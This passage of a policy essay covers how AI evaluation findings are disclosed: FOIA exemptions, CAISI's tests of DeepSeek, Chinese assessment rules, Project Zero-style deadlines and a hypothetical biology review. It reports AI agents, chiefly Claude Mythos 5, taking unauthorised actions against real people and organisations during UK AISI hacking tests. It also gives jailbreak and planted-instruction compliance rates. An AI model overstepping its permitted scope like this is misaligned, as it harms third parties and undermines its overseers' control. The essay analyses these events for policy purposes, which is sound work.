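| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest of the 28 messages is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners for early access before they had finished the rules.

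Exemption 1 covers material that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Citing it is surprising because an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework later. Long-standing rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. If only some passages are classified, FOIA requires the government to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them.

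Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts information that companies share with the government about threats and defensive measures. That law seems unlikely to protect a whole framework that the government wrote itself and showed to companies.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company has mainly had to show that it customarily and actually keeps the information private. The government says it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which AI companies normally keep private. Attackers could also use the published names to learn which firms have had a chance to strengthen their defences and, by elimination, which have not. This is probably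 the government's best argument, but it does not apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and the president's communications with close advisers. It exists so that officials can discuss ideas, including bad ones, without those discussions becoming public. The draft order fits the exemption well because it records discussions with government lawyers before a decision. But it is also the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the review, so withholding it leaves the public without any account of that authority.

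The finished framework fits Exemption 5 less well. US courts have long held that an agency cannot use the exemption's protection for deliberation to hide its "working law", the rules it applies in practice. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, but the government would still have to explain why a document it discussed with a group of companies counts as a confidential communication with the president.

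Judges usually defer to the government about what would harm national security, so Protect Democracy may well lose on the messages about trusted partners. It has a better chance of getting the framework. Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency that withholds a record to foresee a specific harm from disclosing it, unless another law forbids disclosure. Protect Democracy did not ask for any test results, so even a complete victory would not make them public.

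The Trade Secrets Act would be a further obstacle to a request for test results. Federal employees who disclose confidential business information without legal authorisation face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The Act covers information that officials obtain through "any examination or investigation" as well as documents that companies hand over. An official who published an unreleased model's score without the developer's consent would therefore risk prosecution and dismissal, even if the government had run the test.

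Consent removes most of this problem, as it presumably did for the joint reports of 2024. A law could also remove it by authorising publication of specific items, such as the verdict and the main scores. Without such a law, an official who is unsure whether a score is confidential has good reason to withhold it.

### Publishing results about Chinese models

None of these obstacles applies to an open-weight model that anyone can download. Publishing results about such a model discloses nothing that the developer gave CAISI in confidence. This helps explain why most of CAISI's published evaluations of individual models concern Chinese open-weight models. However, a House Science Committee document from January 2026 describes CAISI's task as testing both American and foreign models.

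The series began on 30 September 2025 with an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. AI agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

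CAISI did this testing after release, without a mandate or DeepSeek's agreement. The results were useful to any company choosing a model. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the findings as proof of American dominance. He might not have announced the opposite result as eagerly.

Like redactions, selective publication can mislead even if every published figure is right. Suppose an agency tests ten American and ten Chinese models, and the safeguards of three in each group fail. If the agency publishes only the Chinese results, readers may conclude that American safeguards are better, though the agency's evidence shows no difference.

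This damages the comparison between countries much more than it does the individual results. Outsiders can rerun a test of DeepSeek's weights to check whether CAISI exaggerated, but they can't find out what it found in an unreleased American model. CAISI's comparisons with released American models partly remedy this by giving readers a baseline, but CAISI chooses which models to include, and the comparisons omit problems that developers fixed before launch.

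CAISI could make its record more credible without publishing any confidential scores. It could list every evaluation it has completed, with the date and the subject, and mark those it has not published. It could also commit to publishing its results on Chinese models whether or not they favor American ones. The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that CAISI can be fair, since it included both favorable and unfavorable results for the Chinese model.

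It is unclear whether CAISI is free to do this. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from a website that tracks government actions, reported on 9 June that the White House had told CAISI to halt publication while agencies implemented the new order. The site's figure of more than 40 published evaluations is probably a mistake, because that was how many CAISI had completed, including tests of unreleased models. CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 report on 23 July, so any halt either was temporary or did not cover every model.

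Some members of Congress want CAISI to keep publishing. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praises CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and argues that open findings benefit later researchers. That argument applies equally to findings about American models.

### Who tests first

The order's 30-day window also affects Britain. City AM has reported that Washington asked to test new models before UK AISI does. The order is consistent with that report, since it gives the US government access before "other trusted partners". Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, and the UK did not respond to its questions. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

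The order in which the two governments test a model matters for publication because UK AISI still publishes some results about named American models. Suppose a developer is willing to delay a launch by 35 days for government testing. If the two governments test at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024, each can have the full 35 days. If the US government goes first and takes 30 days, UK AISI has five. It could continue testing after the launch, but by then customers would be using the model and the developer would find it harder to change anything.

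The US government has a reasonable argument for getting access first. Every additional copy of a model or its test results adds a risk of a leak, and the NSA may want to warn American agencies before anyone else learns what the model can do. But if the British government receives the model too late to test it properly, the public loses one of its few sources of government findings. Developers could avoid this by giving both governments access at the same time, unless the unpublished framework forbids it.

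### What China requires and what it publishes

China has published its main rules on generative AI. Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures requires providers to assess and file services that could sway public opinion. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only posts a model's weights for download appears to fall outside them, but someone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China would be covered.

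The national cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. The assessment needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of privacy. In one part of the test, people mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable.

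The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a model that refused everything would fail.

This mandated evaluation mainly tests safeguards against forbidden content. The 2024 document urges companies to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either. A company could therefore complete the assessment without anyone measuring how much its service would help a hacker.

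The company files through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under provincial filing instructions, it submits the assessment report along with items such as the test questions, the list of blocked keywords and the rules for labelling training data. The regulator receives the most detailed material, including much that would help someone evade the safeguards. Under Article 19 of the interim measures, officials must keep any trade secrets and personal information they learn confidential.

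The Cyberspace Administration publishes a register of AI services. It released the first list in April 2024 and had recorded 302 services by the end of that year. Each entry gives the model's name, the company, the province, a filing number and the filing date. Companies must display the model's name and filing number to users. Users can therefore check that a chatbot has completed the process, but not by how much its answers exceeded the pass mark.

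The register lists only successful applications. If a service is missing, the authorities may have rejected it, its application may still be pending, or it may never have needed to apply. The same kind of uncertainty lets developers hide bad scores in Dye's model of voluntary disclosure, although here the regulator creates it. Even so, the register gives Chinese users an official record of which services completed a review, while Americans have no equivalent for the White House's reviews.

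## Who should see an adverse finding, and when

Most proposals favour staged disclosure, in which the evaluator reports an adverse finding to different audiences at different times and in different detail. The developer usually hears first and the public last, but the gap could be a day or a year. The evidence on timing comes mainly from software security and voluntary AI testing.

### From the developer to the public

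The developer should hear first because it can usually do the most about the problem. It can add a filter to a hosted model, keep an open-weight model's weights private, or delay the launch of either. It should also guard the weights more closely, since a dangerous model is more attractive to thieves. It needs the methods, the transcripts and the exact version tested to do this, but only a few of the private test questions. Reporting a result before checking it may waste a week of the developer's work on a false alarm, but waiting too long may mean reporting after the launch, which is usually worse. It therefore makes sense for the evaluator to report within a day or so and say how certain the result is.

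The regulator should hear of an adverse finding at almost the same time as the developer, because the developer has a commercial reason to play it down. The regulator needs the scores, the methods, enough transcripts to judge them, and the developer's reply. It may act on a mistake if it hears too early, but it cannot act before the release if it only hears on launch day.

Voluntary commitments are vague about who should see an adverse finding and when. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the authorities if a model's dangerous capabilities pose an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. A mandate could specify both what a developer must report and by when. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*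 (O'Brien et al., 2024) points to American rules on cyber incidents, which give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour.

Security and health agencies can reduce the harm even if the developer does nothing. They can check whether other models have the same capability, ask DNA manufacturers to improve their screening, or use a model that is good at hacking to find weaknesses in the power grid before attackers do. They need to know what the finding concerns, how it was obtained and how the model compares with existing ones, but they rarely need the developer's trade secrets. Telling them very late may leave no time for countermeasures, which can take months in biology, while telling them before anyone has confirmed the result may divert scarce specialists to a false alarm. An agency might also want to use the capability itself, and O'Brien and colleagues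 suggest that governments credibly signal to other countries that they will not turn such capabilities into weapons.

Allied institutes can repeat the test and warn their own governments. They need the methods in enough detail to run it, preferably with their own questions. If the first institute shares its finding before checking its work, an error can spread to the others and then look like agreement. Delay is particularly harmful with open weights, because people in every country can download the model on the same day.

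Hosts are the cloud companies and platforms that run or distribute a model, and they can refuse to carry it or watch for misuse. Other defenders include DNA manufacturers and the owners of vulnerable software. All of them need to hear about an adverse finding early enough to prepare. They need to know what to look for and when they must be ready, but seldom how the evaluator produced the finding.

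The main drawback of telling many organisations early is that the finding is more likely to leak. Suppose each organisation independently has a 2% chance of leaking it. If seven organisations know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. If 50 know, it is about 64%.

Companies building on the model can add their own safeguards, delay a product or choose another supplier. They need the verdict, the scores and a list of the affected versions. There may be thousands of these companies, so an evaluator should assume that anything they learn will be public within days. But if they learn of the finding only after launching their products, their customers bear the risk. Telling them a day or two before the public is probably about right.

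The public can decide whether to use the model, press for action and judge the regulator. To do this, it needs the verdict, the scores, a comparison with other models and the limits of the test. Announcing the finding while a hosted model still has the weakness encourages people to look for it. But if the announcement comes too late, the public learns of a decision only after nobody can change it. For an open-weight model, it is too late from release day.

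### How software researchers use deadlines

Software security has a well-tested way of timing these steps. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, sends a private technical report on each flaw to the company responsible, which has 90 days to give users a fix. Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it, or at the 90-day deadline if there is still no fix.

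Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers used to let companies set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Attackers were often finding the same flaws, so secrecy did not keep users safe. The team now gives companies 90 days, plus another 14 if they commit to finishing the fix in that time. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days.

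By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws since it began offering extra time in 2015. Companies had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. Only 60 became public without a fix. These are Google's own figures, and they don't prove that the deadline caused the fixes, because companies may have become faster at repairs for other reasons. But most companies can meet the deadline. Google has made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors.

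In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, much earlier than before. Each notice names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and explained that fixes are often slow to reach users because the company that writes them supplies other companies, which have to build them into their own products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a Windows flaw reported to Microsoft on 17 July, with a deadline of 15 October.

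An AI evaluator could publish a notice with the same four facts about a model, but it would reveal more than a software notice does. People expect Windows to have flaws, but serious findings about AI models are rarer, so a notice could cause alarm and draw attention to the model. The evaluator could avoid this by posting a notice for every test it starts, with a date for the results. This would commit it to publishing something without revealing whether it had found anything.

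### Why 90 days does not suit every AI finding

The software rule works because a company can usually repair the flaw. A failing safeguard on a hosted model is similar, since the developer can add a filter and the evaluator can publish afterwards. A dangerous capability is harder to handle. The developer can restrict access to it, or try to train it away and make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users, but other developers will probably reach the same capability soon.

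In 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. When an evaluator finds a new hacking capability in a leading hosted model, defenders may have about that long before anyone can download something similar. If they learn of the finding only when the public does, after 90 days, they lose three of those months. The deadline for telling defenders should therefore be much shorter than the deadline for telling the public.

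For an open-weight model, the useful deadline is before release, while the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, retrain the model, offer it only as a hosted service or abandon it. Keeping a finding secret for ninety days after release would only give the developer time to make a repair that doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

A repair made before release also needs testing. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore has to attack the repaired model as an outsider could after downloading it.

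How early testing has to start depends on how long it takes to retrain and retest the model. If retraining takes 30 days and a second test takes ten, the developer has to receive a finding at least 40 days before release to fix the model in time. A finding on day 10 of a 30-day review arrives only about 20 days before release. It can still stop or postpone the release, but the developer cannot have a repaired and retested model ready by the original date.

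### Proposals for AI

In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues adapted the software model to dangerous capabilities, with a government office as coordinator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report regularly to governments, one another and outside experts. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for better reporting of AI flaws in general. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool they have since built for this. The newest proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

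| Proposal | Who learns of a finding | What the public gets | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | The developer and a coordinator, then those who can respond | Nothing until defenders have had time to act | Left to legislators |
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | No reports under the scheme | Left open |
| Longpre and colleagues | Whoever the person reporting selects | Depends on the recipient | None |
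| Charnock and colleagues | The developer, then its board, then government if the problem persists | A detailed report | At least quarterly |

O'Brien and colleagues, who interviewed 66 experts, give the most attention to what recipients would do with a finding. In one of their scenarios, academics testing a biological design tool before release find that it could help create dangerous viruses. A coordinator tells the defence and health departments, which check the finding in a laboratory and work with DNA manufacturers on better screening. The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

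The plan depends on attackers either not knowing about the capability or not having access to it. Releasing the weights gives them access, and anyone who tests the model can then discover the capability. The plan also gives defenders as much time as possible but sets no deadline, so a government could keep a finding secret indefinitely.

Kolt and colleagues would separate commercial secrets from evidence about risk. Governments, other developers and outside experts would see test results and safety incidents, but only governments would learn how a developer built its model. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. This discourages free-riding, but a developer outside the scheme might not learn that the weights it is about to release have a known danger.

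In their biology example, Kolt and colleagues would also share some risky details quite widely. Only governments would get the list of biology papers used in training, but competitors and experts would also get the fine-tuning methods evaluators used to bring out dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum would keep such methods within trusted networks. Kolt and colleagues require the experts to have very good information security, and a scheme could require the same of competitors.

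Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that eight coordinate with other organisations and only three accept anonymous reports. Users of their tool state whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then can send one report to many recipients. The tool stores nothing by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

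The tool is suited to reporting flaws in models already in use. A serious biology finding made before release should go to only two or three recipients at first, and the tool does not yet format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office. An evaluator could still use a standard form like this one to tell each recipient which version of the model it tested and whether the finding is already public.

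Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read a report first and redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. The proposal's quarterly reports are too slow for a model due for release next week, although it adds targeted investigations after serious incidents.

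None of the four sets a deadline for telling the public about a particular serious finding. A fixed deadline is probably the most useful feature to borrow from Project Zero, provided it applies to the verdict and not to the instructions for an attack.

### The Claude Mythos 5 case

UK AISI disclosed a serious finding within a week in the summer of 2026. It was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with the developers' agreement and some safeguards off. During the tests, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 had already been released, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offered it by invitation only, for defensive security work.

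| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 28 July | UK AISI's security team discovers the activity, and the institute stops the tests within about an hour |
| By 4 August | UK AISI tells GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and they notify the users concerned |
| 4 August | UK AISI publishes a summary and a technical report, and Anthropic comments briefly |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new precautions while its analysis continues |
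| 23 October | UK AISI publishes a study of why the model acted as it did |

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR. The report describes working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI but does not say when the institute told them. Anthropic first commented on the day the report came out. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, in October.

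The public got the verdict, the numbers and an outline of the methods. UK AISI had run its test 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It named GitHub but not the software project that the model had targeted or the people involved. Publishing those names would have exposed the people to unwanted attention, and other readers would have learned little about the risk from them. The project's users might have liked to know that it had been targeted, but its maintainer had already rejected the malicious code.

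Publishing within a week was easier here than it would be for most capability findings. UK AISI had already stopped the activity, it could identify most of the people affected through GitHub, and ordinary customers could not use the model in the tested form. The institute was also reporting a failure of its own precautions, so it did not have to negotiate with a developer over whether to admit it. It still deserves some credit for publishing quickly, because an organisation reporting its own failure has an obvious reason to delay.

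UK AISI published before it fully understood the case. It could not yet say when the model had realised its actions were real, and its longer study took another 80 days. During that time, other evaluators could check their own tests for the same weaknesses. Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, and after both disclosures it changed its conditions for outside testers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks testers to block internet access by default, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is off limits and monitor tests as they run.

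The disclosures also reduced the kind of independent testing that had revealed the problem. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for a few weeks, until the new conditions were in place.

### An invented review of an open-weight model

Suppose a law requires a 30-day review of an open-weight model, starting on 1 March, and the developer plans to release the weights on 31 March. On 10 March, the evaluators find that after a little extra training the model completes 31 of 50 private biology tasks relevant to weapons. The best open-weight model already available completes 12 after the same training, so the release would add a real danger beyond that of the models attackers already have.

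In the first few days, the evaluators tell only those who can check the result or act on it.

| Date | Recipient | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Developer's head of safety and the regulator | Verdict and subject |
| 11 March | A few named staff at each | Scores, methods and selected transcripts |
| 13 March | Government health-security agency | Scores, methods and the kind of misuse |
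| 14 March | One allied institute | Scores and methods, so that it can repeat the test |
| 18 March | All of the above | Result of the repeat test, and the developer's objections |

The allied institute gets 29 out of 50, close to the original score. On 19 March the regulator decides whether to postpone the release, and the plan for telling everyone else depends on its decision.

| Date | If the release is on hold | If the release goes ahead |
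|---|---|---|
| 20 March | DNA manufacturers learn what kind of misuse to prepare for | DNA manufacturers and hosts learn the verdict, the kind of misuse and the release date |
| 23 March | Companies planning to use the model learn that it will be late | Companies planning to use the model learn the verdict and scores |
| 24 March | The public learns that a review led to the delay, and that results will follow by 8 June | The public learns the verdict, the scores, the comparison with the older model and the limits of the test |
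| 31 March | The developer keeps the weights private | The developer releases the weights |
| 30 April | The regulator checks progress on the repair | The regulator checks for misuse and asks whether outsiders have repeated the test |
| 8 June | The public learns the verdict, the scores and the state of the repair | The public learns what the regulator and defenders have done since the release |

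The final date for publishing the scores is 8 June, 90 days after the finding. If the release is on hold, the developer can use the time to remove some of the biology papers from the training data and retrain the model. The evaluators then try to restore the capability with fine-tuning. If the new version completes only 13 tasks, about as many as the older model, the regulator can publish both scores and then allow the release, even before 8 June. If the retraining fails, the public still gets the original scores on 8 June, and the developer might offer the model as a hosted service with strong filters. The transcripts stay confidential in either case.

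If the release goes ahead, the public learns of the adverse finding a week beforehand, when attackers still can't use the model. During that week, hosts can decide whether to carry the model, customers can choose another one, and anyone who thinks the regulator has made a mistake can say so while the decision can still be reversed.

If the DNA manufacturers reply on 21 March that they need three months to improve their screening, the regulator should treat that as a reason to postpone the release. Keeping the finding secret would not give them that time, because anyone could start testing the weights on 31 March.

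The release can be put on hold only if the developer is willing or the regulator has the power to order it. If neither is true, the regulator should tell hosts and defenders the result as soon as it is reasonably confident of it, without waiting for the developer to agree.

### Who may extend secrecy

Project Zero sets its own disclosure deadlines, and the company whose software has the flaw can only ask for more time. An AI developer shouldn't control the deadline either, because it profits from keeping the finding private while its model is on sale. A security agency also has a conflict of interest if it hopes to use the capability. A regulator is a better choice, although it may want to hide its own mistakes.

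A law could let the regulator extend secrecy by 30 days at a time, with written reasons for each passage it withholds. A judge or an independent panel would have to approve any extension after the first. The regulator would also have to show who was using the extra time and for what. Project Zero similarly gives 14 more days only to a company that has committed to a fix. An extension should be easier to get for methods and transcripts than for the verdict. Project Zero publicly labels the cases in which it gave extra time, and an AI regulator could at least publish how many extensions it grants.

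### How a developer can contest a finding

Evaluators make mistakes, and a false report of a biological danger could ruin a small company. The developer should therefore see the draft and have a short, fixed period to reply, perhaps five working days. It might object that the evaluators tested the wrong version or marked wrong answers as right, or that existing models do equally well. In the invented case, the developer can raise these points between 11 and 18 March, while the allied institute repeats the test.

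If the two sides still disagree, the regulator can publish the finding together with the developer's reply. O'Brien and colleagues noted that evaluators and AI companies had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was. A neutral arbiter, like the one suggested for redactions, could settle them, but the regulator should publish by the time the weights are released, even if the arbiter has not ruled. A dispute about redactions alone need not delay publication of the verdict.

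Project Zero has a useful rule that if a company calls a reported flaw invalid or refuses to fix it, the team publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the company's reply. Similarly, an AI developer that calls a finding harmless can hardly claim that the evaluator's conclusion is too dangerous to publish. But a biology evaluator shouldn't publish a working method just to prove the developer wrong, because the method may be dangerous.

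### What should end a delay

Once part of a finding leaks, the regulator should stop treating that part as secret. If a newspaper reports the verdict, the regulator should confirm or correct it and tell people how to protect themselves, though it can still withhold the transcripts. An accurate anonymous rumour is harder to deal with, because the regulator can't confirm it without revealing the finding or deny it without lying. If the regulator has already announced a date for the results, it can point to that date and say nothing more.

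The verdict and scores should be published as soon as the model's weights are released, even if the timetable sets a later date. The same applies if someone steals the weights and posts them online. If thieves have the weights but haven't posted them, security agencies and defenders should see the finding immediately. The public announcement could wait a few days if announcing sooner would help the thieves find buyers.

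Confirmed misuse calls for the fastest response. Hosts and agencies need to know within hours, and the public needs a warning as soon as people can do something to protect themselves. EU confidentiality rules leave room for such warnings. However, Project Zero's record suggests keeping promises modest. Four of its ten exceptions were for flaws attackers were already using, and those cases took between 23 and 101 days instead of the intended seven. A regulator could reasonably promise a public warning within seven days of confirmed misuse, but a complete account will usually take longer.
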